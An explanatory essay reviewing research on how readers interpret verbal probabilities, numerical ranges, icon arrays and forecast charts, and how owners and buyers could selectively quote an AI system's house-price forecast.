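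People also interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the official scale defines them. On average, they took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%, a gap of 10 points. The official bands are at least 33 points apart.

In the 2012 experiment, people's interpretations of the probability words varied with their ideology and their views on climate change. Participants were not randomly assigned a stake in the outcome, so we can't tell from the results how much of this variation came from what they wanted to be true and how much from what they already believed.

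The dual format improved interpretation regardless of people's ideology, but that doesn't mean it reduced the differences between ideological groups. Suppose one group takes "likely" to mean 50% and another takes it to mean 60%, and printing the numbers raises both estimates by 10 points. Both groups are now closer to the official meaning, but they still disagree by 10 points. A format that resists selective reading has to reduce the difference between groups as well as the average error.

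Seven in ten estimates fell outside the band even when it was printed in the sentence. The overlap between terms may be partly to blame, since a reader could reasonably assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" starts. The way the band is written also matters. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which readers gave estimates further from 50% when they saw both ends of a band, as in "66–100%", than when they saw only "> 66%".

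Wintle and colleagues then ran their own experiment with the US intelligence scale, whose bands don't overlap. They recruited 924 people, about half of them from Australia, who had signed up to hear about a larger research project. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each statement, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the report's writers meant.

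Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw only the probability words. A second could click a link to a table of meanings, and a third could hover over a word to see its meaning in a pop-up. The fourth saw the numbers in brackets in the sentence.

The main measure was how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official band for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If someone answered 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

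| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The table and the pop-up did little, partly because most people didn't use them. Only 47% of the people who could open the table did so, and they opened it for about two of the eight statements. In the pop-up group, 46% reported using the feature, even though the instructions pointed it out. Even among people who had looked at least once, the overlap was only 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up. An AI company that explains its probability words on a help page or behind an information icon should expect similar results.

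The experiment shows that brackets help people understand a forecast, but not that they change what people believe about the event. Participants had to say what the authors meant, and those in the brackets group could copy the answer from the sentence. A reader could correctly report that the authors meant 55–80% while believing that the chance is 30%.

Unlike in the climate experiments, political orientation had no detectable effect on people's best estimates. However, Wintle and colleagues asked only one general question about politics, and few participants can have had much at stake in the intelligence forecasts. People who were better with numbers did stay closer to the official ranges.

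Readers can also cherry-pick from a range in brackets. If an AI system calls stable prices "likely (55–80%)", the owner can choose 80% and the buyer 55%. The system has a specific probability to give, so it can prevent this by writing "likely (65%)". Someone could still quote the word without the number, so it may be safer to put the number in the main clause, as in "there is a 65% chance, which counts as likely".

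### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can express the same probability but direct attention to opposite outcomes, an effect psychologists call directionality. "There is a chance of a flood" makes people think about why a flood might happen, while "a flood is unlikely" makes them think about why it might not. Asking people to finish the sentence shows the difference. After "there is a chance of flood, because", they tend to write something like "it has rained a lot". After "it is unlikely there will be a flood, because", they tend to write that it has rained less than last year.

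The choice of phrase also depends on the estimate the speaker is responding to. In earlier research, people more often described a 30% probability as "unlikely" when somebody had just suggested 50%, and as "a chance" when somebody had suggested 10%. "Unlikely" therefore sounds as though the speaker is correcting a higher estimate.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 people in Britain saw either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They interpreted the phrases as similar probabilities, averaging 24% and 19% respectively. Yet 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility".

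The same people imagined a television discussion in which a climate scientist used one of the phrases to describe the chance of a rise in temperature. When the scientist said "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others on the panel, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

Juanchich and colleagues also showed participants a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, then asked them to fill in the missing amount in a sentence. When the sentence described an "unlikely" rise, 60% chose an amount that no model had predicted, compared with 11% when it described "a small possibility". People who passed a comprehension test chose such amounts just as often, so misreading the graph doesn't explain the result. The house-price forecast gives about a one in ten chance of a fall of 4.7% or more. If it described such a fall as "unlikely", some readers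 might conclude that the fall was outside the system's range of possible outcomes.

Another experiment tested four ways of describing the same IPCC projection to 802 people.

| Statement | Scientists out of 100 that readers thought would agree | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| Warming is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
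| There is a 10–33% probability that it will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The numerical version had almost exactly the same effect as "a small probability". Numbers are more precise than words, but they also direct attention, so "a 35% chance that prices fall" makes readers think about a fall. Reported worry hardly differed between the four statements, which suggests that a shift of attention doesn't always change how people feel about a risk, though it can change what they do. In an earlier study that used a computer game, people were less likely to evacuate when they heard that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they heard it had "a small probability".

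The effect of directionality also depends on what people already believe. In the last main experiment, with 873 people, "unlikely" lowered perceived consensus and evidence most when people already thought the outcome would probably happen. When a projection went beyond what they expected, the wording made little or no difference. If house prices work the same way, a buyer who already expects a fall would be especially inclined to doubt the evidence behind a forecast that calls a fall "unlikely".

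Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought". This makes sense for flood warnings, where the danger is that people ignore a small risk. It is less convincing for a forecast meant for both owners and buyers, because positive wording about a price fall draws attention toward the fall instead of away from it. The choice of phrase also lets anyone slant a 20% chance of a crash without misstating it, since an owner can write that a crash is unlikely and a buyer can write that there is a real chance of one.

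The IPCC's advice to give both sides of a risk seems better here. The forecast could give a 35% chance that prices fall and a 65% chance that they hold steady or rise. "Hold steady or rise" is better than "do not fall" because readers of the 3°C projection reacted to "likely … not" much as they did to "unlikely". These experiments compared one-sided statements, so they did not test whether a two-sided sentence balances people's attention.

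### The case for words

If vague wording makes wishful judgments easier, as Kunda's account implies, words should be riskier than numbers. M. David Piercey tested this in an accounting setting in 2009 and found that people's preferences swayed their probability judgments more when they expressed them in words than in numbers. Someone who writes "possible" doesn't have to decide between 10% and 40%. Piercey studied people making their own judgments, while readers of an AI forecast receive someone else's, so his result is most relevant when readers summarize the forecast for themselves or a colleague.

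Still, many professionals, including doctors and intelligence analysts, prefer words. Wintle and colleagues say this is mainly for fear of false precision, because a number can make a judgment look like a measurement or calculation. The same worry applies to AI forecasts. When separate runs disagree as widely as they did in Murphy's bad case, an average reported as 35.2% would look much more exact than the process that produced it.

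Vague words are a poor solution because they don't show where the vagueness comes from. "Likely" could mean that a forecaster is sure the chance is about 70%, or that the forecaster is unsure of the chance but leans towards yes. The IPCC has this problem with "about as likely as not", and tells its authors not to use the phrase when they don't know. Rounding to "about 35%", or saying in a separate sentence that the runs disagreed, would be more informative.

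Professionals' resistance to numbers may also fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial that Alan Barnes led in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011. Analysts put a score out of ten beside each verbal probability, as in "very unlikely (1/10)", and some objected at first that readers would think the numbers came from scientific measurement. Barnes reported that they got used to the practice, and that the numbers drew more attention to the judgments in their reports. He was promoting the change and the trial had no comparison group, but his account suggests that the dual format can work in an organisation that is hostile to it at first.

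Another reason to include a word is that readers given only "35%" may choose their own when they tell someone about the forecast, and the owner will probably choose "unlikely". A forecaster who provides both the number and a standard term at least gives them a term to copy.

### Language models and probability words

A language model that writes a forecast also has to choose these words. The IPCC workshop briefing says that AI "cannot" assign confidence or likelihood ratings because they require human judgment about the quality of evidence, physical mechanisms and expert knowledge that may not yet be in print. It adds that, in recent research, general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident, while specialised models had difficulty capturing the reasoning behind the IPCC's confidence levels. Guidance for the panel's special report on cities accordingly tells authors not to use AI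 to write assessment text or draw scientific conclusions.

The objection that AI systems cannot judge likelihood is too strong in general, since the best ones now forecast many events about as well as superforecasters do. But those events mostly settle within months, so developers can check whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, which nobody can do for a projection for 2100. The objection is stronger for confidence ratings, which depend on how good the evidence is and have no outcome to score against.

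Choosing a probability word for a finished forecast is much easier than rating climate evidence. Once a system has produced a probability such as 65%, ordinary software can look up the matching term in a published table, so the same number always gets the same word. The model's judgment then matters mainly in the written rationale, which might include claims that forced sales "could" follow a rise in interest rates or that a recovery "remains possible". These words aren't tied to a number and don't affect the Brier score.

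Models also interpret probability words when they summarise other people's reports. If a report says only that an outcome is "likely" on the IPCC scale, a model that turns the word into a single figure could choose anything from 66% to 100%, as a human reader could. Readers of the summary may then mistake the model's interpretation of one word for a finding of the original report.

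## Numbers, ranges and the quoting of one end

Numbers make a forecaster's meaning clearer than words do, but one forecast can yield many different numbers, and someone has to choose which to publish. An AI system forecasting house prices could give the chance of a fall, the average change, or the 80% prediction interval, with or without explaining which changes inside the interval are more likely. What owners and buyers can quote depends heavily on this choice.

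### Four versions of the same forecast

Every quotation in this table is faithful to what the system printed.

| Version | What the system prints | An owner could quote | A buyer could quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single probability | There is a 35% chance that prices fall. | "a 65% chance that prices don't fall" | "more than a one in three chance of a fall" |
| Point estimate | Prices will change by about +2%. | "prices are going up" | "a rise of only 2%" |
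| Bare range | Prices will change by −4.7% to +8.7%. | "up by as much as 8.7%" | "down by as much as 4.7%" |
| Range with its distribution | The most likely change is about +2%. There is an 80% chance of a change between −4.7% and +8.7%, and a 10% chance of one beyond each end. | "most likely a rise, possibly of more than 8.7%" | "possibly a drop of more than 4.7%" |

The two quotations of a single probability sound different but contain the same information. If the buyer tells her sister there is a 35% chance of a fall, her sister has the system's full answer to that question.

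Users can cherry-pick a single probability by choosing which question to ask. A buyer could ask whether prices will rise by less than 3%, perhaps because that is the rate of inflation, get an answer of 58%, and report that prices will probably lag behind inflation. An owner could ask the same system whether prices will fall by more than 5%, get an answer of 9%, and report that a serious fall is very unlikely. A single probability is hard to cherry-pick only if somebody fixes the question in advance, as forecasting tournaments do.

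A point estimate gives people the least to choose from, but only because the system has already left out the risk of a fall, so the owner doesn't have to. A reader who sees only +2% can't tell that prices fall in about one in three such cases.

The bare range is the easiest to cherry-pick. Its ends lie on opposite sides of zero, so the owner and the buyer can each quote a number that suits them, and nothing shows how likely either number is. The ends also depend on how wide an interval the forecaster chose. A 50% interval would run from −1.5% to +5.5%, and a 95% interval from −8.2% to +12.2%. A buyer who saw the 95% interval could write that prices might fall "by as much as 8.2%", although the chance of a fall of at least that size is only one in forty.

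Describing the distribution gives a careful reader much more information. It does less to prevent selective quoting, because someone can still quote only one end of the range.

### What people picture inside a range

When a range appears on its own, readers have to guess which values inside it are more likely. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found in three studies that these guesses vary substantially from person to person. It made little difference whether the range described a probability or a quantity. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), which advises the European Food Safety Authority, says readers commonly guess that all values are equally likely, that the middle is more likely, or that the two ends are.

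Some people who see a range don't picture a distribution. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes research by Johnson and Slovic on environmental health risks, in which about half of the people shown a range took the top figure to be the correct one.

For the house-price range, symmetrical guesses about how likely each change is cause only moderate errors. A reader who thinks every change from −4.7% to +8.7% is equally likely, and that nothing outside the range can happen, would put the chance of a fall at 35%, which happens to be right. A reader who pictures a bell curve cut off at the two ends would say 31%. Lopsided guesses cause much larger errors. Suppose an owner assumes that changes become steadily more likely towards the top of the range, and a buyer assumes the same towards the bottom. Both have read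 the range correctly, but the owner would put the chance of a fall at 12% and the buyer at 58%.

*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motives and worldviews affected the distribution they perceived behind an ambiguous numerical range. The ranges concerned climate change and US gun laws, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020).

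Dieckmann and colleagues checked whether the effect came from a lack of skill by adjusting for numeracy and for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The effect remained. This makes sense, because a bare range doesn't show which values within it are more likely, so even a reader who is excellent at arithmetic has to guess the shape of the distribution.

The effect weakened when Dieckmann and colleagues made the correct interpretation clear. Hart and colleagues report that a graph of the distribution reduced the effect, and in one case eliminated it. They also report that a best estimate and a stated confidence level help people interpret a range.

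These results don't show whether the effect comes from readers' wishes or their prior beliefs, though the 2020 paper by van der Bles and colleagues attributes it to prior beliefs. The distinction matters less than usual for an AI forecaster, because the system can report the shape of its own distribution. Readers can still disagree with the forecast, but they no longer have to guess the shape.

Dieckmann and colleagues concluded more broadly in 2017 that designers should judge displays of uncertainty partly by how much the displays encourage motivated reasoning. They presented this as a new criterion.

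An AI system can describe the shape of the distribution in a sentence. For house prices, it could write that changes close to either end of the range are less than half as likely as changes close to +2%. This is because a bell curve is about 44% as high at the ends of an 80% interval as it is in the middle. A fan chart shows the same shape with shading.

A range may also worry or reassure people, depending on their temperament. In experiments by Paul Han and colleagues, described in the 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, people read about their risk of colon cancer as either a single figure, such as 9%, or a range, such as 5% to 13%. In text, the range made people more worried on average, but optimistic people reported less worry with the range than with the single figure. They may have focused on the 5%, though the experiments didn't establish that.

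### Quoting only one end

The media often quote only one end of a range. Kause, Townsend and Gaissmaier (2019) give several examples in *Framing Climate Uncertainty*. *The Guardian* wrote that crop yields across Africa "could decline by as much as 50%" by 2020, and *Live Science* that sea levels could rise "by as much as 3 feet" by 2100. These examples don't show how common the practice is. The idea for the research came from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who had noticed that journalists were much more interested when he said a consequence "could be as high as" some figure than when he said it was "unlikely to be greater than" the same figure.

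Kause and colleagues told 512 Americans about a projection for Greater London in the 2050s, which gave an 8 in 10 chance that winter precipitation would increase by between 3% and 33%, and a most likely increase of 15%. Participants also saw a graph of the distribution. They imagined explaining the projection to a friend in London who was deciding whether to vote for expensive flood protection, and chose between saying that precipitation "could have increased by as much as 33%" and saying that it "is very unlikely to have increased by more than 33%".

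"As much as 33%" and "very unlikely to be more than 33%" are both true statements about the top of the same 80% interval, but they make different claims. The first means that an increase of 33% is possible, without indicating how likely it is or ruling out a larger one. The second means that an increase above 33% has a low probability, in this case 10%, but leaves open whether the increase will be close to 33% or close to nothing. The first phrase makes people think about how high the figure could go, while the second makes them think about why it won't go higher. "A small possibility" and "unlikely" differ in much the same way.

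Of the 512 participants, 375 chose "as much as" and 137 chose "very unlikely". Democrats and people who expected more severe consequences from the extra rain were more likely to choose "as much as". These tendencies were weak, and together the traits that Kause and colleagues measured explained only a small part of people's choices.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Participants rated the severity of the consequences after choosing a statement, so choosing the more alarming one may have made them more alarmed. Kause and colleagues point out that they found only a correlation. Because both statements left out the 3% and the 15%, the study can't show how many people would have passed on the whole range given the option.

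The second study provides better evidence about cause because Kause and colleagues randomly assigned 385 other Americans to read one of the two statements, both attributed to a member of the London Assembly. Those who read "as much as" expected consequences about a third of a standard deviation more severe. Kause and colleagues had predicted a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but they found no such difference. People who were good with numbers were just as susceptible as everyone else.

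People who read "very unlikely to have increased by more than 33%" were less concerned than those who read "as much as 33%", but their estimates were no more accurate. When asked how much precipitation would increase, they said 27.9% on average, compared with 29.4% for those who read "as much as 33%", not a significant difference. Both averages are close to 33%, the only number in either statement, and nearly double the projection's most likely value of 15%.

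Owners and buyers can both quote the same end of a forecast range for house prices to suit themselves. The buyer can say that prices could fall by as much as 4.7%, while the owner can say that they are very unlikely to fall by more than 4.7%. A neighbour who hears either statement may think that the AI's central forecast is a fall of around 4%, when it is actually a rise.

Kause and colleagues suggest putting numbers beside verbal probabilities, as in the dual format, and using simple graphs. Adding numbers would turn "very unlikely" into "very unlikely (10%)", but it would not help with "as much as", which contains no probability word. A forecaster can fix both phrases by always printing an end of the range with its probability. "There is a one in ten chance that prices fall by more than 4.7%" is about as short as either of the slanted versions, and someone who copies it will pass on the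 probability too. A determined buyer could still remove the probability, but would have to edit the sentence rather than just stop quoting early. No experiment here tested that wording, so its advantage is a reasonable guess.

Putting the most likely value in the same sentence as the range would also help. "Prices will most likely rise by about 2%, but the change could plausibly be anywhere from −4.7% to +8.7%" is harder to quote in part than three separate bullet points. The sentence still needs to include the range's 80% probability, because "plausibly" is vague.

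### Icon arrays and wishful beliefs

People who hear only one end of a range lack information they need. An icon array is meant to avoid this by showing a probability plainly. It is a grid of small figures, often 100, with the coloured ones representing people who will experience some outcome. Health communicators often recommend icon arrays, and they reduce several kinds of confusion about risk. For the house-price forecast, a grid could show 100 cities with the same forecast, 35 of them coloured to represent falling prices.

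Strueder, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Motivated Interpretations of Survival Rates in Icon Arrays*, tested icon arrays in a situation where people would strongly wish for one outcome. They asked 399 American women to imagine giving birth 22 weeks into a pregnancy and to consider whether the baby should receive intensive care, which offered some chance of survival, or comfort care, which offered none. Half the women saw an icon array showing that 15 of 100 such babies survive with intensive care, and the other half saw one showing that 45 do.

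An earlier experiment had found that women were just as over-optimistic after seeing an icon array as after seeing the numbers alone. Strueder and colleagues suspected that a woman could accept a figure of 15 in 100 as a description of other people's babies and still believe that her own baby would do better. They tried to prevent this by having some women state their own baby's percentage chance of survival immediately after the array appeared. At the same point, the others only had to state how many babies out of 100 would survive.

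Of the women who gave a probability for their own baby, 92% answered correctly, as did 99% of those who gave a count. The women then marked what they believed "at a gut level" about their baby's chances on an unnumbered sliding scale from no chance of survival to certain survival.

Among the women who had given a count, those who had seen 15 survivors placed their baby's chances 41% of the way along the scale on average, and those who had seen 45 placed them 56% of the way along. Asking the women about their own baby's chances didn't significantly reduce this optimism. A woman could write that her baby had a 15% chance and, moments later, mark a much higher chance on the scale.

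Difficulty placing a percentage on an unmarked scale doesn't account for all of the women's optimism. Strueder and colleagues tested this by asking the same women about the chance of drawing a blue marble from a jar in which 15 or 45 of the 100 marbles were blue. Their gut-level answers were significantly lower than those for the baby.

The gut-level answers also predicted the women's choices. Of those whose answers were above the median, 91% chose intensive care, compared with 41% of the rest. The survival rate in the array made no significant difference to the choice. Optimism may not have caused these choices, though. Women who placed more value on preserving life were also more likely to choose intensive care, and some women may have felt more hopeful because they had already decided to try everything. A parent can also reasonably want intensive care when the chance of survival is 15%,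 so not every such choice was an error.

An owner's hopes for house prices are presumably much weaker than a parent's hopes for a child, although these women were only imagining the situation. The result still shows a limit to what a clearer format can do. Dieckmann and colleagues reduced biased readings of a range by removing an ambiguity, but the icon-array experiment had hardly any ambiguity to remove, and the women could repeat the number correctly without believing it. An owner might likewise report the 35% accurately and still plan as though prices could not fall.

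Weaker preferences can also affect how people see an icon array. In *Predecisional Distortion of Risk Information Seen in Icon Arrays*, Strueder, Park and colleagues compared how people reacted to 3% and 6% risks of death from two treatments. The 6% risk seemed worse, relative to the 3% risk, when it belonged to the treatment people wanted less. Adding icon arrays didn't significantly reduce this distortion.

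Prior beliefs can have a similar effect. In *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension*, people estimated two probabilities whose correct values were 25% and 75%, a difference of 50 points. Those who used icon arrays gave estimates 39 points apart when the data fitted common beliefs, but only 23 points apart when the data didn't. Participants who got the same kind of information as written counts gave highly inaccurate estimates whether or not the data were believable, so belief made no detectable difference. Icon arrays gave more accurate estimates overall, so a format can improve average accuracy and still leave people with different beliefs further apart than a confusing format would.

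### Whether stated uncertainty costs trust

A forecaster could avoid the problems of ranges by printing only +2%. Many experts are tempted to leave out uncertainty in this way because they expect the public to trust them less if they admit it. The earlier evidence on ranges was mixed. In the studies of environmental risks covered by the 2019 review, 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite.

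van der Bles and colleagues later tested the worry directly in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group instead read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

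Combining the four experiments gives the following effects, in standard deviations, compared with an estimate on its own.

| | Estimate with a range | Estimate with a verbal statement of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made the number seem less certain, as it should, and reduced trust very little. The verbal statement reduced trust several times as much, perhaps because it gave people a reason to doubt the number but no indication of how much to doubt it. AI companies often print a general warning that their systems can make mistakes. If people react to such a warning as they did to the verbal statement, it would reduce trust in a forecast more than a proper interval would, while giving them less information.

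The third experiment compared more ways of writing a range, using a news story about a fall in unemployment. Trust in the number didn't drop significantly when the text gave the estimate followed by the range, as in "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", but it did drop when the text gave only the range. This is another reason to print a most likely value along with the two ends. Writing the uncertainty as "±99,000" also lowered trust, but a similar format didn't lower it significantly in the fourth experiment.

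That fourth experiment used figures on migration, an issue that divides British opinion. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the official figures less than other people, whichever version they read. Adding a range didn't widen the difference, so people who disliked the number apparently didn't use the admission of uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss it. However, the experiment measured trust in the number, and two people can trust a range equally while picturing different distributions inside it.

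van der Bles and colleagues then ran a test on the BBC News website. Readers of an article about unemployment saw the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, and they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did. The word "estimated" had no detectable effect, so it doesn't seem to be an adequate way to convey uncertainty.

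In the second online experiment, some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but the width made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was. Without some context, people may notice that a range exists but not take in its size. Someone who reads that house prices will change by −4.7% to +8.7% may need to be told that the range includes both a fall and a rise, and whether it is wider or narrower than usual.

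All of these figures described the present or the past and came from official statisticians. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) studied predictions and presented most of them as the work of a statistical model, so their research is the closer match for AI forecasts. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, and ten of the studies were about basketball, baseball and American football.

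In a typical study, participants first predicted a number, such as the total points in a football game. They then saw the model's best guess of 45 points, and half of them also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. They then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned a bonus if the one they submitted was close to the result.

People chose the model's prediction only about 3 percentage points more often when it came with an interval. The direction was the same in 11 of the 12 studies, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. These studies found no sign that an interval drives people away, which is a common fear.

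However, Gaertig and Simmons cite studies in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily check who had been right. Users of AI forecasts often can't easily check either, since they may have to wait a year for the outcome. But in the sports studies, the effect of the interval didn't depend on whether participants had seen the model's past results.

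The effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice either. In one study, Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants sensible predictions and gave others predictions that they had deliberately made worse by random amounts. Adding an interval was no less persuasive when the prediction was bad. An honest AI system therefore shouldn't lose readers' trust by printing its intervals, but the added trust doesn't show that readers have judged the forecast well, because a badly calibrated system would gain just as much.

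Ranges can also protect a forecaster from blame after the event. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010, *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*) asked people to evaluate forecasts in hindsight. People tended to blame the source less, and find it more credible, when it had given a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. A company that cared mainly about its reputation could exploit this by publishing wider ranges than its evidence justified, which would also give owners and buyers more extreme numbers to quote.

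## Charts of uncertain forecasts

A chart can show the whole distribution behind a range, so readers don't have to guess which values are more likely. But anyone can crop a screenshot of it and post it with their own caption, so a good chart has to be clear and also hard to misuse when someone shares only part of it.

### What the main displays show

A fan chart shows a forecast's most likely path over time as a line, with shaded bands around it that widen further into the future. Suppose the house-price forecast used a dark band for 70% of outcomes and a pale band for 90%. A year ahead, the dark band would run from −3.4% to +7.4% and the pale band from −6.6% to +10.6%. A buyer could point to the bottom of the pale band and call it the AI's worst case, although one outcome in twenty would be lower.

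A quantile dotplot divides the distribution into equally likely outcomes and draws each one as a dot. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, and seven would lie below zero in the house-price forecast. Readers can count dots instead of judging the size of a shaded area. If someone crops the chart at zero, it shows only seven or thirteen dots, and readers can't convert that count into a probability without knowing that the full chart had 20.

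An ordinary dot plot looks similar, but each dot is one forecaster's best guess. The US Federal Reserve publishes a well-known example. The spread of the dots shows how much the forecasters disagree, not how uncertain the outcome is. If nine AI systems made best guesses of price changes between +1% and +3%, an owner could truthfully write that every system expected prices to rise, even though each system might also give a chance of between 28% and 42% that prices would fall. Plotting the average from each of several runs of one system would create the same false impression of certainty.

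Forecasters also draw spaghetti plots, in which each line is one simulation or one model's prediction. If an AI system drew 20 simulated paths for house prices, about seven would show prices ending the year lower than they started, and the lowest would typically end about 8% down. If it drew 100 paths from the same forecast, the lowest would typically end about 11% down, so the buyer could pick out a more alarming path even though the forecast hadn't changed.

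A forecaster with several models can merge their forecasts into one summary. If three models' forecasts for the chance of a fall are 28%, 35% and 42%, a summary based on the median would show only 35%. Readers then have no extreme forecast to pick out, but they also can't see that the forecasts differed.

### The Bank of England experiment

*Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England working paper published in July, compared six ways of showing an inflation forecast for an invented economy. The participants were 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including central bank staff, financial journalists and doctoral students in economics. They answered questions about five charts and earned a bonus for correct answers.

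The six displays included a box-and-whisker plot and a "speedometer". In the box-and-whisker plot, a box covers half of the outcomes and thin lines extend to 99% of them. The speedometer is a dial with a needle at the most likely value and printed probabilities for each zone. The table gives estimates for the general public.

| Display | Ease of understanding, from 1 to 7 | Knew that outcomes near the forecast were more likely | Gave the right probability for a range |
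|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 54% | under 1% |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 68% | 50% |
| Range | 4.0 | 60% | 17% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 60% | under 1% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 3.9 | 59% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 65% | 42% |

Fan charts raised the share of people who gave the right probability by 50 percentage points over point forecasts. Much of this gain arises because a point forecast contains no probabilities to read. The box-and-whisker plot and the speedometer are fairer comparisons, and the gain over them was only about 8 points. Half the public still got the question wrong with a fan chart, compared with about a fifth of the experts.

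Point forecasts were the easiest to understand and the most misleading. Half the public correctly said they couldn't tell from a point forecast how much uncertainty there was, but the other half thought there was little. People made a similar mistake with the dot plot, reading agreement among nine forecasters as a sign that the outcome was fairly certain.

The fan chart also gave people some idea of the shape of the distribution, but about a third of the public missed that outcomes near the central line were more likely than those further away. The shading may therefore need a sentence of explanation under the chart.

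McMahon and colleagues then tested what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. The paper's abstract refers to 1,600 participants, but each person did the task twice and the analysis uses 1,598 observations, so the number of people may have been closer to 800. Participants studied 12 years of inflation in an invented economy and predicted inflation for the next three. They then saw the central bank's forecast, either as a point forecast or as a fan chart, and could revise their predictions. Next they learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the forecast by a randomly chosen amount, and revised again. Finally, they saw an updated forecast and made their last revisions.

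Before people saw the bank's forecast, 65% of their predictions for the last of the three years were within half a percentage point of it, and after they saw it, 90% were. The forecast error brought the share back down to 65%, and the updated forecast raised it to 84%.

At first, the predictions of people who saw a fan chart were about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than those of people who saw a point forecast. But after errors that moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the final year, the fan-chart group was on average 0.05 points closer to the bank's forecast than the point-forecast group, and 0.25 points closer if the error was large and upward. The groups did not differ significantly across all errors, or after the updated forecast appeared. McMahon and colleagues interpret the drift away from the forecast as lost credibility, though they did not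 measure trust itself.

The width of the fan made no significant difference to this protection, but it affected how uncertain people were. When asked for a range that would "almost certainly include" the true value, participants gave ranges that were, on average, narrower than the range that had held the middle half of past inflation figures. A fan covering 90% of outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of that historical range, while a 70% fan had little effect at first. For house prices, readers would learn more about uncertainty from the 90% band, but it would also let the buyer quote −6.6% instead of −3.4%.

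The experiment tested whether people understood forecasts, not whether their wishes affected how they read them. Participants earned money for accuracy and had no reason to want inflation in an invented country to be high or low. An owner might read a fan chart correctly and still not believe it, as happened with the icon arrays of survival rates.

A 2024 review by the economist Ben Bernanke advised the Bank of England to drop fan charts, saying they added little useful information, and the Bank has since moved towards scenarios. McMahon and colleagues argue that a central bank shouldn't abandon a reasonably well-understood display without a suitable replacement.

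### Election forecasts that look wrong

Readers want a particular result much more strongly in an election than in a forecast of inflation in an invented country. On the last day of the 2016 US presidential campaign, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning. Donald Trump won, and many people concluded that the forecast had failed, although a candidate with a 29% chance should win fairly often.

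*In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on how people respond to such surprises. The participants were 498 people with ties to swing states, with about equal numbers who had voted for Joe Biden, voted for Donald Trump or not voted in 2020. They followed ten simulated presidential elections between an invented Democrat, Davis, and an invented Republican, Roberts. Each participant chose one candidate to support throughout and gained money when that candidate won, so most had both a political and a financial reason to care.

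Before each election, participants saw a forecast on a realistic website. In two of the ten elections, one for each party, the favourite lost. After learning each result, they rated their trust in the forecast and chose a display for the next one.

The four displays were a text summary, a quantile dotplot with 100 dots, a shaded interval, and an animation in which balls fell through rows of pegs to form the distribution. The text summary gave Davis's and Roberts's chances of winning, in the form "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", and a range of electoral votes for each.

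By the last election of the first experiment, people chose the text 44% of the time, the dotplot 37% and the interval 18%. People then chose the dotplot over the animation by 66% to 34%, and the text over the dotplot by 56% to 44%. Their trust ratings differed much less than their choices. A clear sentence with the chances of both outcomes may therefore be enough for a company that wants people to keep using its forecasts after a surprise.

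People were more likely to choose a display again if its last forecast had been correct. They also tended to return to one that had predicted a win for their own candidate, though this effect was weak or absent for some displays. The candidates were invented, so few people can have had firm beliefs about their chances, and the preference for favorable forecasts looks more like wishful thinking than a response to prior knowledge. It could still reflect a general belief about which party tends to win. When participants explained how they had chosen, fewer than 1% gave a reason of this kind, while 22% mentioned accuracy.

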